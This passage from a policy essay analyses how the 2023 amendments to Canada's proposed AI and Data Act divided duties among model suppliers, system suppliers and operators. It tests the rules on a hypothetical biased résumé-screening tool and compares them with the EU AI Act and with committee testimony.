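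Some of this contracting would have been useful. A supplier that cannot see its customers' results can ask for them in a contract, and a clause requiring the employer to report complaints might be the only way for the software firm to learn that its tool was marking women down. The burden would have been heaviest for small firms with no lawyers of their own and little power to make a large customer agree.

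Sookman returned to the subject on 1 June 2026, when the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology was studying AI in Canada's strategic industries (*Evidence Number 041*, 2026). He testified that contracting takes longer under laws "like AIDA" and sometimes "just grinds to a halt" when the parties cannot agree on how to allocate risk, which standards to apply and which terms to pass down to subcontractors. He said the problem was worst when the parties were not Canadian. He was drawing on his experience negotiating hundreds of technology agreements, some of them while AIDA was before Parliament.

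This is first-hand evidence, but it comes from the person who made the prediction, and he gave no figures and named no deals. He also opposed introducing a general AI bill at that time, and he discussed AIDA together with privacy laws and the banking regulator's guidance. His testimony therefore cannot show how much of the delay came from the way AIDA assigned duties. Some of it may have come from uncertainty about whether the bill would pass, which a bill with precise duties for each role would also have caused.

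## What did the 2023 amendments put in its place, and did they solve the problem?

The amendments that Champagne sent to the committee on 28 November 2023 would have deleted section 5(2) and the definition of a regulated activity. Each duty would instead have applied to a company that supplied an AI model, supplied an AI system or ran one. ISED called these "distinct obligations based on each organization's role".

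The amendments solved much of the problem. A company that only designed a system would no longer have had to monitor it, and the seller of a hiring tool could have read in the Act itself what it had to do before launch. The amendments worked less well for general-purpose systems such as chatbots, and they did not define what it meant to manage a system's operations.

### The new duties

A new section 5.1 limited the rules to making systems and models available in interprovincial or international trade, and to running systems used in that trade. Designing or developing a system no longer created a duty by itself. A consultancy that only drew up a design and handed it over would have had no duties, and ISED wrote that companies would not need to demonstrate compliance during research and development.

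Design work still mattered, because many of the new duties applied before a system was launched. The first company to supply a system had to "ensure" that its own staff or a contractor had done the required work.

The amendments also listed seven classes of high-impact use: employment, decisions about services to individuals, biometrics, online content moderation and ranking, health care and emergency services, courts and tribunals, and policing. A system was high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell into any of these classes. A general-purpose system was one its makers meant to be used, directly or after adaptation, in many fields and for many tasks, including some they had not thought of.

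| Role | Main duties | Section |
|---|---|---|
| First supplier of a machine learning model for use in a high-impact system | Set up measures on the data used to develop the model and on the risk of biased output; prepare a model card, a document describing the model | 9 |
| First supplier of a high-impact system | Assess intended and reasonably foreseeable uses; set up and test mitigation measures; build in features for human oversight; make sure the system is reliable and robust; write a manual | 10 |
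| Operator of a high-impact system | Set up and test mitigation measures; have people oversee the system; let users give feedback; publish a description of how it uses the system; respond to serious harm and report it | 11 |
| First supplier of a general-purpose system | Set up measures on data; assess reasonably foreseeable uses; set up and test mitigation measures; build in features for human oversight; make best efforts to let the public recognise AI-generated output; have a qualified third party assess compliance | 7 |
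| Any supplier of a general-purpose system | Give users, or publish, a plain-language description of its capabilities, limits and risks | 8 |
| Operator of a general-purpose system | Set up and test mitigation measures; have people oversee the system; respond to serious harm and report it | 8.2 |

Companies in every row except "any supplier" also had to keep records. A company that resold someone else's product had much less to do. It had to pass on the model card or the manual, and if it sold high-impact or general-purpose systems, it also needed a written accountability framework covering staff roles, training and risk policies. Operators of these systems needed a framework too, and every company could scale its framework to the size of its business.

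The merged text by Austin and colleagues shows that breaking any of sections 6 to 12 remained an offence, with the same fines and the same due diligence defence. The offence of obstructing the minister or an auditor still applied to a person who "carries out a regulated activity", even though the amendments removed the definition of "regulated activity".

### How the roles fitted together

Dividing duties by role can leave gaps. For instance, a model's maker would have had no duties under AIDA if it had given the model away outside the course of trade. Section 10(1)(f) addressed this by requiring the first supplier of a high-impact system to ensure that any machine learning model in it had a model card and that the measures on data and bias were in place, even if nobody had sold the model separately.

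Operators were a further backstop. Under section 11(1)(a), an operator with reasonable grounds to believe that someone had skipped the work required before launch had to ensure that it was done and keep the records. Operators did not have to audit every supplier, but they had to act if they noticed, for example, that a manual was missing.

Model developers had complained that they could not know what their customers were doing. These rules would have partly reversed the problem, by making a firm that built on a free model answer for training data it had never seen. That is a real burden, but lighter than the developer's, because the firm could choose a better-documented model, while the developer of a free model cannot choose its users.

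Companies also often alter systems that they did not build. Under sections 8.1 and 10.2, certain changes turned a system into a "distinct" one, so the duties that applied before a first launch applied again. For a high-impact system, a change qualified if it could create different risks or make the mitigation measures less effective. ISED wrote that it meant to cover only changes "so substantial" that they altered how a system would meet its obligations, but the clauses had no such threshold.

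The reporting duty changed the most. Under the 2022 text, every person responsible for a high-impact system had to notify the minister of actual or likely material harm. The amendments gave this duty to operators alone and limited it to serious harm. An operator had to investigate if it suspected serious harm or suspected that its safeguards against such harm were failing. If the operator confirmed the problem, it had to stop the system until better safeguards were in place, report to the AI and Data Commissioner, and notify the commissioner when it restarted the system.

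Developers would no longer have had to report harm they could not see, but no clause required operators to tell them about it. Suppliers would have passed model cards and manuals to customers without receiving equivalent information in return. A developer that wanted to learn of failures would still have had to ask for reports in its contracts.

### The résumé-screening tool again

Recruitment is in the first class of the schedule, so the tool is high-impact without any need to guess at future regulations. The five companies would have come out as follows:

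- **The software firm** is the first supplier of a high-impact system. It must finish the section 10 work before selling the tool, and give each employer a manual. It no longer has to publish a description unless it also manages the tool's operation.
- **The employer** is probably an operator, because it sets the cut-off score. It must test its own safeguards, have people oversee the tool and publish a description of how it uses it.
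- **The labelling firm** owes nothing, since the amendments removed the old duty on anonymized data.
- **The cloud host** probably owes nothing, but it still has no definition of "manages the operations" to rely on.
- **The model maker** could owe nothing, a few duties or a long list of them.

The model maker's position depends on how a regulator classifies a free language model. Section 9 covers models made available "for incorporation into a high-impact system", and the model maker could say that it released its model for general use, without hiring in mind. A regulator might then call the model a general-purpose system, which would bring in the whole of section 7, including the third-party assessment. The new definition of an AI system counts against that classification, because it describes a system that *uses* a model, but people do design published language models "to be adapted for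 use" in many fields.

The employer, which has stores only in Manitoba, would have had a harder time arguing that the Act did not apply to it. Under the 2022 text, the test was whether the employer managed the tool in the course of interprovincial trade. Section 5.1 instead covered any system that someone made available in such trade, and the software firm sells the tool across Canada. The employer could have replied that section 5.1 has a separate line for managing a system's operations, and that it uses the tool only for local hiring. A court would have had to choose between these readings.

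Suppose again that the tool marks women down because the old hiring decisions favoured men. The amendments make responsibility much clearer. The software firm trained the model on those decisions, so it must show that it had measures in place for that data and tested its safeguards. The employer must show that it tested its own safeguards. If the employer learns that the software firm never compared scores for men and women, the employer must make sure someone does.

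It is less clear that anyone would have to report the discrimination. The amendments did not define "serious harm", and ISED's examples were death and bodily harm, so a lost job opportunity might not qualify. The employer must let "users" comment on the tool's performance, but that word may mean its recruiters and not the women who applied.

If the employer raises the cut-off score from 60 to 80 and this makes a safeguard against bias less effective, the tool might become a distinct high-impact system. The employer could argue that adjusting a setting does not change the system, but nothing in section 10.2 settles whether that is correct.

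### Mistakes in the government's own guide

In the guide it sent the committee with the amendments, ISED described some of the duties wrongly. It stated that section 8(1) required *operators* to publish a plain-language description of a general-purpose system, but the clause applies to a person who *makes the system available*. If one company sold a chatbot and a bank ran it, a reader of the guide would have expected the bank to publish the description, when the duty was the seller's.

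The guide also listed reporting serious incidents as a requirement of section 7, which covers first suppliers, but that duty is in section 8.2, which covers operators. It described section 9(1)(b) as covering risks of both harm and biased output, but for models the clause mentions only biased output.

The guide had no legal force, so a court would have followed the clauses instead, and the errors would have been easy to correct. But the amendments were meant to show each company which duties it had, and the department responsible for them had confused suppliers with operators in its explanation to MPs.

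The law firm Fasken (2023) found a similar problem in the definitions. An AI system was defined as one that used a "model", while the duties in section 9 applied to a "machine learning model". Fasken thought it unclear whether the difference left some models unregulated.

### How the roles compared with the EU's

ISED wanted the amendments to bring AIDA closer to the European Union's AI Act. That Act gives duties to providers, who put systems on the market or into service, and to *deployers*, who use a system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes. The definition of a deployer appears in the Future of Life Institute's compliance questionnaire, *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* (2025).

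The grocery chain would plainly be a deployer under the EU definition because it uses the tool in its business, whether or not setting a cut-off score counts as managing operations. The EU Act also has separate rules for providers of general-purpose *models*, whereas the Canadian amendments regulated general-purpose *systems* and left the status of a model on its own unclear.

The two laws treated changes similarly, but the EU rule is clearer about who becomes responsible for the changed system. Under the EU rule, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider must give it some information, materials and access, as the Future of Life Institute explains. ISED intended whoever controlled a change to be responsible for it, but the Canadian clauses only treated the changed system as distinct and did not require the original supplier to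 help.

The EU has since amended its Act, with the changes taking effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) still describes the law in terms of providers and deployers. But Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation Has Been Published* reports that the duties for high-risk employment systems, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The whole Act is expected to take effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). It is therefore too early to tell from Europe how well dividing duties by role works for hiring tools.

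### What witnesses and companies thought

Jennifer Quaid, the law professor who testified on 5 December 2023, supported passing the bill but urged care in drafting the duties along the value chain. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, she wanted regulations to include indicators that investigators could verify independently. She also wanted companies to report regularly, because a commissioner who only asks for information case by case learns too little about the industry. The amendments provided for incident reports and for orders to produce information, but not for regular reports.

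Two days later, Alexandre Shee told MPs that the amendments made some progress by covering more steps in the supply chain and requiring records of data. But he said they still left out the data work he had complained about, which he put at 80% of the work in AI (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence Number 102*, 2023). He was mainly concerned about the people who do this work, some of them children earning a few cents a task. He proposed that companies disclose how they collected and labelled their data and what they had done to rule out child or forced labour.

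Shee was right that data firms had no duties of their own under the amendments. Whoever first supplied the model or system was responsible for measures on data. That is a reasonable way to deal with biased data, since the developer chooses what to train on, but it would not have given the public any information about the workers.

On 7 February 2024, Meta's Rachel Curran told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the amendments would "box Canada into a regulatory framework" while other countries were still negotiating theirs. She preferred the flexibility of the original version and thought the duties for general-purpose systems were too close to those for high-impact ones.

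Amanda Craig of Microsoft objected that the definition of a general-purpose system could cover "quite a broad swath of technology". She warned that a restaurant chain's software for managing stock and reducing food waste would face the same requirements as facial recognition. Her warning seems wrong for software built only to manage stock, because it is not designed for use in many fields. It is closer to the truth if the chain uses a general chatbot for the same job, because operators of general-purpose systems had duties even if their own use was harmless.

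Two briefs dated 1 March 2024 proposed moving these duties towards customers. One came from Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models and sells them to businesses. Its *Submission to the Committee for Study of AIDA* (2024) proposed that the organisation deploying a general-purpose system should assess its effects, reduce its risks and label its output, with "appropriate support" from the model developer. Cohere argued that the deployer knows the context and may have retrained the model. It also cited research, including Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) and Steed and colleagues (2022), as evidence that reducing bias in a base model does not reliably reduce it in the finished application.

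That evidence is a good reason to make deployers test their own applications, which section 8.2 would already have required of operators. It is a weaker reason to excuse developers, because section 7 covered only reasonably foreseeable uses, so a developer would not have had to predict everything a customer might try. Under Cohere's plan, a small business might have had to assess a model it could not inspect.

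Cohere had a stronger case when it asked for definitions of "made available" and "manages the operations", because every new duty used one of these phrases, or a close variant, to identify who owed it. Cohere also asked for a threshold so that trivial changes would not create a new system.

The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) made a similar argument about a business that uses a language model to answer customers. Without a contract, it wrote, the model's developer would not know about this use and could not meet its obligations. It also complained that the government's definition of a general-purpose "system" really described a model. Unlike Curran, the Chamber wanted important details in the Act rather than in later regulations, so critics from business disagreed about how much the amendments should have settled.

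### After the bill died

On 9 March 2026, Teresa Scassa told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that AIDA would have created "ex ante measures for different actors within the AI value chain", meaning duties that apply before any harm occurs (*Evidence Number 027*, 2026). Her description fits the amended version better than the 2022 text. She added that the signals "now seem clear" that AIDA would not return.

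Scassa pointed out that Canada still regulates AI through privacy law, guidance from regulators, technical standards and a directive on automated decisions in the federal public service. Much of this is voluntary or limited to one sector, and none of her examples was a general law dividing duties among model makers, system suppliers and operators. She expected a future privacy bill to include rules on automated decision-making. Three months later, Evan Solomon tabled Bill C-36, the successor to C-27's privacy reforms.
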